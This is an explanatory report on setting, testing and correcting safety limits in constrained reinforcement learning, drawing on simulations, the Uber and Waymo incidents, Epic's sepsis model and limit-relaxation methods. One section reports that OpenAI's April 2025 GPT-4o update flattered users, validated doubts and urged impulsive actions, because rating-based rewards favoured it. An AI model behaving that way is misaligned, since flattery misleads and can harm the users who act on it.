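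In theory, choosing at random among all the saved versions of a model solves this problem, but Elenter and colleagues consider this impractical. They prove that a flexible enough model will come close to meeting the requirements without this random choice. Their proof assumes, among other conditions, that the requirements can be met with some margin.

### What a tighter limit costs in reward

In simulations, reward can disappear quickly as a limit tightens. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on eight tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. For each task they tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ran each one ten times, and plotted the average reward against the average cost. They also compared three ways of setting the multiplier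 at two different limits. Together, these experiments took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

The table gives their results on the navigation tasks with the update rule described above:

| Task | Reward at a limit of 25 | Reward at a limit of 10 | Average cost at a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 41.80 | 42.43 | 9.61 |
| Goal | 22.83 | 6.62 | 9.06 |
| Push | 4.38 | 0.59 | 8.88 |
| Button | 5.59 | 0.47 | 7.78 |

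The average cost was within the limit of 10 on all four tasks, so the limit was feasible. Meeting it did not reduce the robot's reward on Circle, but reduced it by 92% on Button. The Circle results alone would have given an engineer no reason to expect that loss.

The effect can also vary within one task. On Hopper, a one-legged running robot, reward fell steeply as cost went below about 25, changed less between 25 and 300, and became sensitive to the limit again above 300. The reward lost by tightening a limit from 200 to 100 would therefore be a poor guide to the reward lost by tightening it from 25 to 10.

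These curves also reflect flaws in the training method. On a task with a four-legged robot, the average reward was 3,387 at a limit of 25 but only 2,727 at a limit of 400. A looser limit can't lower the best possible reward, so training at 400 must have missed better policies.

The earlier experiment that applied a limit of 20 to six tasks fits the same pattern. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* uses tasks from the same set of simulated environments, Safety Gymnasium, and normally sets the limit at 40 for Button and 35 for Push. Lowering the limit to 20 cut the standard algorithm's reward from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button and from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push. The algorithm still met the limit on both tasks, with average costs of 18.50 and 19.82, and kept between a quarter and two-fifths of its reward, although the paper warns that tight limits can make complex tasks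 infeasible.

On the running tasks, a limit of 20 was looser than the usual 5, but it raised reward by only 1% to 7%. The same limit was therefore very restrictive for some robots and made little difference to others.

The two studies used different training settings, but their Button results are consistent:

| Source | Limit | Average cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues | 10 | 7.78 | 0.47 |
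| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* | 20 | 18.50 | 2.62 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 25 | 26.73 | 5.59 |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* | 40 | 38.25 | 8.96 |

Reward rises fairly steadily with the permitted cost, and there is no obvious point at which a limit changes from reasonable to too tight.

Spoor and colleagues recommend limits of 50 and 150 for Button. They chose these to test algorithms on both a steep and a flatter part of the curve, so the limits are not estimates of how many collisions would be acceptable in a real building. If a company could accept only ten collisions, the curve would be a reason to delay using this robot rather than raise the limit to 50.

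### Policies that comply by doing nothing

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained a simulated racing car on a track with eight barriers in its path. The cost was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the car spent touching a barrier, and the limit was 25. With no limit, a standard algorithm earned a reward of 1.3 and had an average cost of 269.

Three standard algorithms subject to the limit had average costs between 20.9 and 23.0, so all three met it. Their rewards were only 0.1 to 0.2, because the cars had almost stopped moving forward. If only the costs had been reported, all three algorithms would have looked successful.

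An engineer can detect this by calculating the results of a policy that does nothing. For the hospital, that means prescribing no blood thinner. If doing so would lead to 50 bleeds and 500 clots per 10,000 patients, a recommender with 55 bleeds and 490 clots is doing very little, even though it easily meets a 1% limit on bleeds.

Whether doing nothing counts as safe depends on which harms the limit covers. Stopping a car is harmless on an empty track but might cause a crash on a motorway.

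### Failed method or impossible limit?

Tetteh and Fleming also trained the racing car with a method that gave it a bonus whenever an image-recognition model judged the view from its camera to be safe. They set three different limits:

| Limit | Average cost | Reward, including the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42.5 | 63.8 |
| 25 | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| 35 | 46.5 | 63.9 |

The results for 15 and 35 come from one run each, and the result for 25 matches the average of three runs. Changing the limit had no clear effect on cost or reward. The method missed all three limits, but at least 25 and 35 were feasible, because the cars that barely moved had met the limit of 25. Without that result, a reader could take this table as evidence that all three limits were impossible.

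It is harder to tell whether a car could meet the limit and also race well. Tetteh and Fleming report that their full method did both, with a reward of 31.8, an average cost of 22.5, and four of its five runs within the limit. However, most of that reward was probably the bonus, which can be worth up to 0.1 per step, or 100 over an episode. The standard algorithm earned only 1.3 without it. On new tracks, the full method's average reward was 0.07, slightly less than the 0.10 of a standard method that barely moved. The study doesn't establish that a useful policy exists within the limit.

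Spoor and colleagues give a clearer example of a method failing to meet a feasible limit. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, they also tried a more elaborate rule for updating the multiplier, designed to reduce swings in cost. Its average cost was 27.47, compared with 9.06 for the simpler rule. They tested only one configuration of the elaborate rule, so another might have done better. An engineer who had tried only that configuration could easily have concluded that the limit was too tight to meet.

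Chance can affect the result as much as the method does. In a simulator with dense traffic, Tetteh and Fleming trained a car five times with the same method and limit, and the final multiplier ranged from 0.10 to 0.93. In the run with the lowest multiplier, 55% of test episodes exceeded four times the limit, and in the run with the highest, the reward collapsed. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to chance variation in the first costs the system encountered. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about whether a limit is feasible.

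One policy that meets a limit proves that the limit is feasible. Any number of failed attempts leaves open the possibility that a better method would succeed. To show that a limit is infeasible, engineers need an argument that covers every policy. Physics sometimes supplies one. A car travelling at speed v can stop within a distance D only if it brakes at

v² / (2D)

or harder. At 10 metres per second with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, that is 5 metres per second squared. If the brakes can manage only 4, no policy can stop the car in time, although one might steer around the pedestrian or drive more slowly to begin with.

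### Limits that conflict

Two limits can each be feasible alone but impossible to meet together. The hospital could limit either bleeds to 1% of patients or clots to 3%. But in its invented table, the best policy with a 1% bleeding rate leads to clots in 3.6% of patients, so no recommender could meet both limits. For this reason, *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a study of systems with several limits, assumes in its analysis that a single policy can meet all of them with some margin.

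*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) describes a test of such a conflict in a toy driving simulation. A car learned from demonstrations, with one limit on its total acceleration and another requiring it to brake hard enough for pedestrians. When a pedestrian appeared nearby, the car sometimes had to exceed the acceleration limit to stop in time.

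| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 18% |
| Car trained with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Car trained with both limits, equal priority | 14% |
| Car trained with both limits, pedestrians first | 0% |

When the car had only the acceleration limit, it stayed within that limit but hit more pedestrians than the demonstrator did, because it couldn't brake hard enough. When both limits had equal priority, training reduced the overall size of the violations, and the car broke both to some extent.

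For the last row, Andrews and colleagues steadily reduced the penalty for harsh acceleration relative to the penalty for braking too gently. They prove that this meets the more important limit and breaks the other by as little as possible, provided that the more important limit can be met and the problem has a simple mathematical form called convexity. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their car, although the experiment agreed with it. A hospital with limits on both bleeds and clots would similarly have to decide beforehand which limit matters more. Otherwise, the relative sizes of the two penalties will determine the priority during training.

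### Judging feasibility without a simulator

Researchers used a simulator to choose the limits in these studies. Spoor and colleagues drew the curve for Button from 250 runs, which took 8.75 billion steps in total. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 8.75 million episodes, while the hospital has records of 10,000. Good results at limits chosen this way show that an algorithm works when someone has found a suitable limit beforehand.

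The hospital knows that a limit of about 2% is feasible, because its doctors meet it. It needs other evidence to know whether a much lower limit is feasible. It could estimate the lowest achievable bleeding rate from patients who took no blood thinner. But doctors tend to withhold the drug from patients who are likely to bleed, so this estimate may be too high. If those patients bled at a rate of 1.2%, a limit of 1% would look impossible even if the lowest achievable rate for all patients were 0.5%.

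People using a deployed system can also override a limit that is too tight, which none of these simulations included. Meta's engineers did something similar when they ignored or deleted release checks that raised too many false alarms. If the hospital's recommender withheld the drug from nearly everyone, doctors would probably prescribe it anyway to patients at high risk of a clot. The recorded bleeding rate would then partly reflect the doctors' choices. To learn whether the recommender itself could meet the limit, the hospital would have to log every override and analyse those patients separately.

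## When have limits proved far too loose?

A limit that is too loose can go unnoticed for years, until someone is hurt, whereas people usually notice quickly when a limit is too tight because the system stops being useful. Accident investigations, recall notices and developers' accounts document several limits that were too loose. Some restricted the wrong quantity, some had no effect on what the system did, and some relied on a measure that stopped tracking the harm. In one case, there was no limit on the harm that occurred. A fifth cause appears in simulations, where a limit on an average hides severe events.

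### A limit on the wrong quantity

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, reconstructed the software's decisions from the car's data and published its account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

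Uber had limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, it braked as hard as the limits allowed only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

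Uber chose this rule because the software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and needless violent braking is dangerous too. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking can be reasonable in a system under development. But Uber limited how harshly the car could brake without setting a comparable limit on the risk of hitting someone.

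| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 seconds | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.5 seconds | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
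| 0.2 seconds | The suppression ends and the alarm sounds |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator turns the wheel |

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and had about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance would have required a steady deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which is more than Uber's limit of 7 but less than the 9 that police calculated the car could manage on that road.

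The limit on how quickly braking could build up was even more restrictive. At 5 m/s² each second, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking without the one-second delay, but within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. If the build-up limit had also been 20 m/s² each second, the value Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

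The rule also relied on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television programme, according to records, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated its system on 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

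Uber later removed the suppression and let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company also kept Volvo's system on, put two people in each car and cut the top test speed from 45 mph to 25. The software began to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed, and to allow for people crossing away from marked crossings. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at 25 mph, so the suppression had not been necessary, at least at that speed.

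Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Dividing 3 by the number of trips without a death gives an upper confidence bound of about one death per 17,000 trips. If each trip were ten miles long (an invented figure), that would be about 550 times the death rate on American roads. The bound would have shown how little the clean record proved, but not what was wrong. The cars also had a person on board ready to intervene, and two people until autumn 2017, so off-policy evaluation would have had few records of emergencies that the software handled alone.

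A slower rollout would have put fewer pedestrians at risk, but it probably wouldn't have revealed the fault before someone was hit. A direct test could have revealed it in time. Operators routinely met people crossing away from marked crossings, and Uber could have tested the software on the motorised dummies it already used to train operators on a closed course.

### Limits that did not bind

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The collision damaged the car and hurt nobody. Waymo filed a recall notice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, for the software in all 672 of its driverless cars.

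According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions coincided:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
2. The software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

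A damage score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do, so that a car needn't swerve for a plastic bag. If a pole gets a low score, hitting it counts as almost harmless, and a limit on expected harm has no effect on the car's path. The notice doesn't include the score or how Waymo set it, and it lists the cause as not reported. The fault could have been in the score or in the threshold at which the car would react.

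Waymo had updated both the software and the map in every car by 6 June. The new map included hard edges near poles, which would help even if a pole still got a low score.

Waymo's cars continued to hit other roadside objects. A second recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The cars had minor collisions with chains, gates and utility poles between 2022 and late 2024, according to newmobility.news' *Autonomous car specialist Waymo recalls more than 1200 vehicles in the U.S* (2025).

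Off-policy evaluation could easily have missed the fault with the pole. If engineers had used the damage score as the cost, hitting a pole would have added almost nothing to the estimate, and a confidence bound would have made that wrong estimate look precise. Counting every contact with an object as a cost would avoid this. A slower rollout probably would not have helped much, since the affected software dated back to March 2022 and the four conditions rarely occurred together. Engineers would have been more likely to find the fault by placing poles in a test car's path.

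Two recalls from 2026 involved cars that responded too weakly to hazards. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and then slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had applied an interim remedy to the affected cars by the time it filed the notice in May.

The June notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerns cars that could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. Sometimes the cars failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second problem resembles that of the simulated car that had to choose between braking gently and stopping for pedestrians. A rule against entering construction zones won't keep a car out if the car wrongly gives another rule priority.

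A rule can also stop applying too soon. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let cars that had stopped for a school bus drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's reported overall crash rate can be low despite these faults because floods, construction zones and stopped school buses make up a small part of all driving. For the same reason, the faults would barely change a confidence bound on crashes per mile. A staged rollout would reveal the fault with flooded lanes only if a road flooded during one of the stages, and old records would contain few floods to estimate from. Engineers would need to test each hazard separately, or at least record how the cars respond whenever they meet one.

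### A proxy that drifted from the harm

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off. This cut-off acts as a safety limit because it determines how many cases the system may miss. Lowering it catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at standard cut-offs, caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It therefore missed two cases for each one it caught and raised about seven false alarms for each correct alert.

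According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the University of Michigan researchers had used a low cut-off, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. That is true, but a higher cut-off would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases, so no cut-off could have fixed both problems.

The researchers also disagreed with Epic about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them argues that Epic's definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Hospitals bill differently, so a model can predict the codes well but the illness poorly.

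The meaning of a score can also change over time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted daily alerts at a fixed cut-off of 6 as COVID-19 arrived. Between the period three weeks before each health system's first case and the period three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

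The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Even so, the unchanged cut-off gave staff a much larger workload.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. They found the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

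| Health system | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better. When the old one caught 60% of cases, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But no single cut-off suits all four systems. A cut-off of 25 would miss more than 40% of cases at Michigan, but at the other three it would catch more than 60% and cause more false alarms there.

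Epic recommends a cut-off of 25 as a starting point for evaluating its sepsis model, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested that cut-off at three hospitals near Boston, using a version of the model not tuned to local patients. The model caught 62% of sepsis cases. There were six false alarms for each correct one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they counted individual predictions, which the software updates every 15 minutes. The second count is probably closer to what staff would experience.

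Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce this burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the model became barely better than chance at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. They suggest that muting after early false alarms suppressed later, correct alerts.

The methods for testing a limit would have worked well here. A hospital can run the model in shadow mode, as the Boston hospitals did. Unlike a dose, a prediction can be checked without changing anyone's treatment, so coverage is not a problem. If the model caught 33 of the first 100 sepsis cases, the 95% interval would be about 24% to 42%, which rules out a true rate of 60%. At the average sepsis rate in the four-system study, a hospital would see 100 cases in about 3,000 visits.

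Releasing the model one hospital at a time, and checking it locally at each, would also have exposed the differences between hospitals. A single test before release could not have predicted the pandemic, but a daily count of alerts would have shown its effect within weeks. Many health systems install such tools without checking them locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first version.

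### No limit on the harm that occurred

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

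Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in a live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so no result could exceed a limit on it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and decided to release the new version.

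The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or sycophancy, even if it can't measure them precisely and the live tests look good.

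The live test measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so an increase in the harm could look like an improvement. A larger test would only have tightened the confidence bound on the wrong quantity. Off-policy evaluation based on old ratings would have had the same flaw.

A slower rollout could have reduced the number of people affected. The rollout took one day, and OpenAI recognised the problem about two days after the full release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a first stage with 1% of them would have involved 5 million people. But a small live test had already failed to reveal the problem, and a longer one would have helped only if someone had read the conversations or the complaints as well as the ratings.

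### Averages that hide severe events

OpenAI's live test also combined the results of many users. Average approval can rise when most people enjoy a flattering answer, even if a few act on it and are seriously harmed. OpenAI hasn't reported how the harm was distributed, and the other real cases don't isolate this problem either. Experiments with simulated robots isolate it more directly.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that one long violation is often worse than several brief ones with the same total cost. In their test, an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle, and each step inside a forbidden zone costs 1. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the limit on average cost is 5. For each batch of training episodes, they recorded the longest unbroken violation as a share of the episode, then averaged the worst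 tenth of the batches.

In the hardest version of the task, two training algorithms had the same average cost during training, 0.11 per step, but in the last third of training their longest violations averaged 20% and 50% of an episode. In a 50-step episode, that means 10 and 25 consecutive steps in the forbidden zone.

The algorithm with the shorter violations produced the final policy with the higher average cost, 8.28, which was well over the limit. The other algorithm's final policy averaged 0.01. The length of violations during training can therefore supplement the average cost of the finished policy, but can't replace it. Each result comes from only three training runs.

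A finished policy can also meet the limit on average and still have bad episodes. In an easier version of the task, one policy met the limit of 5 with an average cost of 4.94, while the worse half of its episodes averaged 6.35, a fairly small gap.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences. It compared CPO, a standard algorithm that limits average cost, with a method that uses the whole spread of costs. This method checks the costs of recent episodes against a spread that the designer considers acceptable. If the two differ too much, training ignores the reward and only reduces cost until they agree again. The table covers the last fifth of training on four navigation tasks, with a limit of 25. Rewards are averaged over the episodes that stayed within the limit.

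| Task | Episodes within the limit, CPO | Episodes within the limit, SteinGate | Reward, CPO | Reward, SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.8% | 98.7% | 19.21 | 9.77 |
| PointCircle | 77.5% | 99.2% | 47.16 | 46.15 |
| CarGoal | 25.7% | 99.8% | 22.86 | 12.65 |
| CarCircle | 57.8% | 99.7% | 18.24 | 16.77 |

The new method prevented nearly all violations on the two Circle tasks with little loss of reward, but it lost almost half the reward on the two Goal tasks.

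These results don't cleanly show that the average concealed the violations. CPO also exceeded the average limit on some tasks, most clearly on CarGoal, so part of the difference comes from its failure to enforce that limit. The share of episodes over the limit also doesn't show how far over they went. If 74% of episodes have a cost of 33 and the rest have a cost of 2, the average is just under 25, and the 74% exceed a limit of 25 by only 8.

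A confidence bound on the share of bad episodes would reveal this kind of problem, while a bound on the average would not, however many episodes it included. Violations this common can be detected with very little data. Even on PointCircle, where CPO did best, the chance of seeing no violation in 20 independent episodes would be less than 1%. Off-policy evaluation could estimate the same share from old records, given enough coverage. In a staged rollout, engineers would need a guardrail metric that counts bad episodes. Violations that are both rare and severe would still be hard to find with any of these methods.

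### Which loose limits become known

Nearly all the real cases came to light because something had already gone wrong, so they are a biased sample. Suppose 100 companies each run a system whose limit allows one death per 10,000 uses, and each system has been used 1,000 times. About 10 of the companies will have had a death, and investigators will find that their limits were too loose. The other 90 have equally loose limits but have not had a death.

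Reporting rules add to the bias. There is a public record of an empty Waymo car hitting a pole in an alley because the company had to notify NHTSA. The number of recalls therefore doesn't show that Waymo's limits are looser than those of companies that drive or disclose less. The weakness of Epic's first model became known because university researchers had the patient records and chose to check it. Users of the sycophantic model could see the problem for themselves, but a subtler change in its advice might have lasted much longer.

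For the same reason, the cases can't show how common each cause is. A limit on the wrong quantity is easy to identify after a fatal crash, when investigators can examine every second of data. If a system meets its average limit but causes one severe accident in several years, its operators may blame bad luck and keep the limit.

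## How can a limit be corrected once the system is running?

If the hospital finds that its limit is unreachable or allows more harm than anyone intended, it can stop the recommender, choose a new limit and retrain. Other methods avoid this restart. One loosens an unreachable limit during training but penalizes the loosening, another trains a policy that takes the limit as an input, and a third estimates the limit while the system operates. Because these methods make the limit easier to change, the hospital needs rules about who may change it and on what evidence.

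### Loosening a limit at a price

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, treat the designer's limit as a first proposal, which training can adjust. For a system with a reward and a cost, the problem becomes

maximise E[R] − h(u) subject to E[C] ≤ d + u and u ≥ 0.

The relaxation u is the amount added to the limit, and h(u) is a penalty that the designer chooses. The penalty is zero when u is zero, and each further unit of relaxation increases it by at least as much as the one before.

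At the best policy for a given limit, the Lagrange multiplier λ equals the reward gained per unit of extra cost allowed. It falls as the limit moves away from the floor. The method therefore loosens the limit until

h′(u) = λ,

where h′(u) is the price of the next unit. Beyond that point, more relaxation costs more than it gains.

In the hospital's invented trade-off table, each extra bleed allowed prevents 2.8 clots between 50 and 100 bleeds per 10,000 patients, and 0.6 clots between 100 and 200. Suppose no policy can bring bleeds below 50, and the hospital can reach the points between those in the table by choosing between policies at random. It asks for a limit of 40 bleeds (0.4%) and sets the penalty for adding u bleeds to that limit at h(u) = βu²/2, measured in clots. Allowing one more bleed then adds about βu clots to the penalty. With β = 0.05, this equals the 2.8 clots prevented when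 u = 56, so the method raises the limit to 96 bleeds (0.96%).

| β | Limit after relaxation | Clots per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68% | 450 |
| 0.05 | 0.96% | 371 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 360 |
| 0.005 | 1.6% | 324 |

The hospital asked for 0.4% every time but got 0.68% or 1.6%, depending only on β. The designer has replaced one number that is hard to choose with another. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) points out that an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit restores the original limit. If the penalty grows by a constant amount per unit, the method is the same as subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward.

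During training, u grows whenever λ is above βu. An unreachable limit pushes λ up at first, but then loosens until some policy can meet it, so λ settles instead of rising forever.

In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) tested a method that can relax limits, with a penalty for doing so, on a simulated robot. The robot had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third, the only one that earned reward. They deliberately set minimums that it could not meet. With a standard method, the robot never monitored the third area, but the new method led it to divide its time among all three. Raising the penalty reduced how far the minimums were relaxed.

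Their algorithms assume that the exact reward and cost of each policy are known, and the paper leaves learning from samples to later work. Without a simulator, the hospital would have to find λ from its old records or by trying policies on patients.

The method also loosens whichever limit restricts the reward most, unless the designer sets a higher penalty for loosening that limit. If the hospital had one limit on bleeds and another on paperwork errors, training would probably loosen the one on bleeds.

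### Policies that take the limit as an input

A hospital that wants to lower its limit from 1% to 0.8% could avoid retraining if its policy accepted any limit as an input. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train such a policy in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but it learns by acting, so training it requires a simulator or a real system. Two other approaches need only logged data.

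Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the system keeps the proposals that satisfy

cost so far + lowest expected future cost after this action ≤ d.

An engineer can change the limit d at any time because training doesn't involve it. Of the actions that satisfy the condition, the system takes the one with the higher expected reward. If neither action satisfies it, the system takes the one with the lower expected cost.

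A conditional sequence model works more like a program that completes sentences. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains one to predict the next action in a logged episode from the recent history and the reward and cost still to come. In operation, the engineer enters the desired totals for reward and cost, and the system subtracts each reward and cost as it occurs.

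Chemingui and colleagues tested both approaches on 38 simulated tasks. They used two limits at a time and applied the higher one to the harder group of tasks.

| Limits | Tasks within the limit, policy switching | Tasks within the limit, sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 25 |

Policy switching was clearly better, but at the strictest limits it failed on more than half the tasks. The benchmark was designed for looser limits. An engineer who tightens a limit in response to an accident is therefore moving into the range where these methods are least reliable.

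Newer sequence models exceed their cost limits less often. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on cost and gave more weight to logged episodes with high reward and low cost. Averaged over three limits, their model's cost exceeded the limit on 5 of 34 tasks, compared with 11 for the original model. On the worst task, its cost was still about two and a half times the limit.

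They also analyse how far the results can be from the requested totals. With unlimited data, the gap is at most proportional to

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε measures how random the outcomes are, and α is the share of logged episodes with the requested combination of reward and cost. If α falls from 10% to 0.1%, the bound grows about 80-fold. A high reward at a very low cost is usually what the engineer wants and what the records rarely contain.

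Randomness is a more serious problem for the hospital. Suppose its doctors gave half their patients a high dose with a 3% risk of bleeding, and the other half a low dose with a 1% risk. A sequence model with a target of zero bleeds imitates the episodes that had none. Of those, 49.5% involved the high dose, so the model would prescribe it 49.5% of the time. The bleeding rate would fall from 2% to 1.99%.

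Policy switching has a different weakness here, because it applies the limit to each patient separately. If a fifth of patients have at least a 3% risk at any dose, and the system lets the others reach 1%, the overall rate is

0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%.

The hospital could meet its 1% limit by holding the others to 0.5%, but the switching rule doesn't search for that solution. The rule's safety guarantee assumes perfect cost estimates and weakens as outcomes become more random. When the same dose can lead to either a bleed or no bleed, the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

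A requested limit can also lie outside the range of the data. In the original tests of the sequence model, a simpler imitation method received limits higher than any cost in its records. Its cost rose sharply on one task, and its reward fell on others. The sequence model stayed within the limit. This result is encouraging for looser limits, but it is little evidence that the model can meet limits lower than any logged policy's cost.

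### Estimating the limit during operation

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* presents SPOT, an algorithm for limits that nobody knows in advance. SPOT assumes that the system observes a reward, a cost and a noisy sample of the true limit after every action. It averages the samples from a window of recent episodes and adds a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The window grows as experience accumulates.

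Suppose the samples so far average 1.0 and the margin is 0.3. The pessimistic variant of SPOT uses a limit of 0.7, and the optimistic variant uses 1.3. An engineer can also choose a limit between the two. With 100 times as many samples, the margin falls to 0.03 and the two variants' limits are nearly equal. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier, as it would with a fixed limit.

With either variant, the total reward lost and the total violation over T episodes both grow roughly as √T. If the total violation were 5√T, the average per episode would fall from 0.5 after 100 episodes to 0.05 after 10,000. Earlier algorithms that are given the limit from the start have the same rate of growth.

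The bound on violations applies to a sum of signed differences, so an episode 2 below the limit cancels one 2 above it. The bound is also uninformative for many episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one of its terms is √(S × A × H⁴ × T), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the number of episodes. With 100 patient states, 25 doses and 10 steps, this term is larger than the worst possible total until about 250,000 episodes.

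The bigger question is where samples of the true limit would come from. A car in a foreign country can photograph speed signs, and a blurred photograph is a noisy sample of a real limit. The paper's other examples fit less well. Dose trials for a new drug, for instance, normally fix the acceptable rate of side effects beforehand and then find which dose reaches it, so the unknown quantity is the cost rather than the limit.

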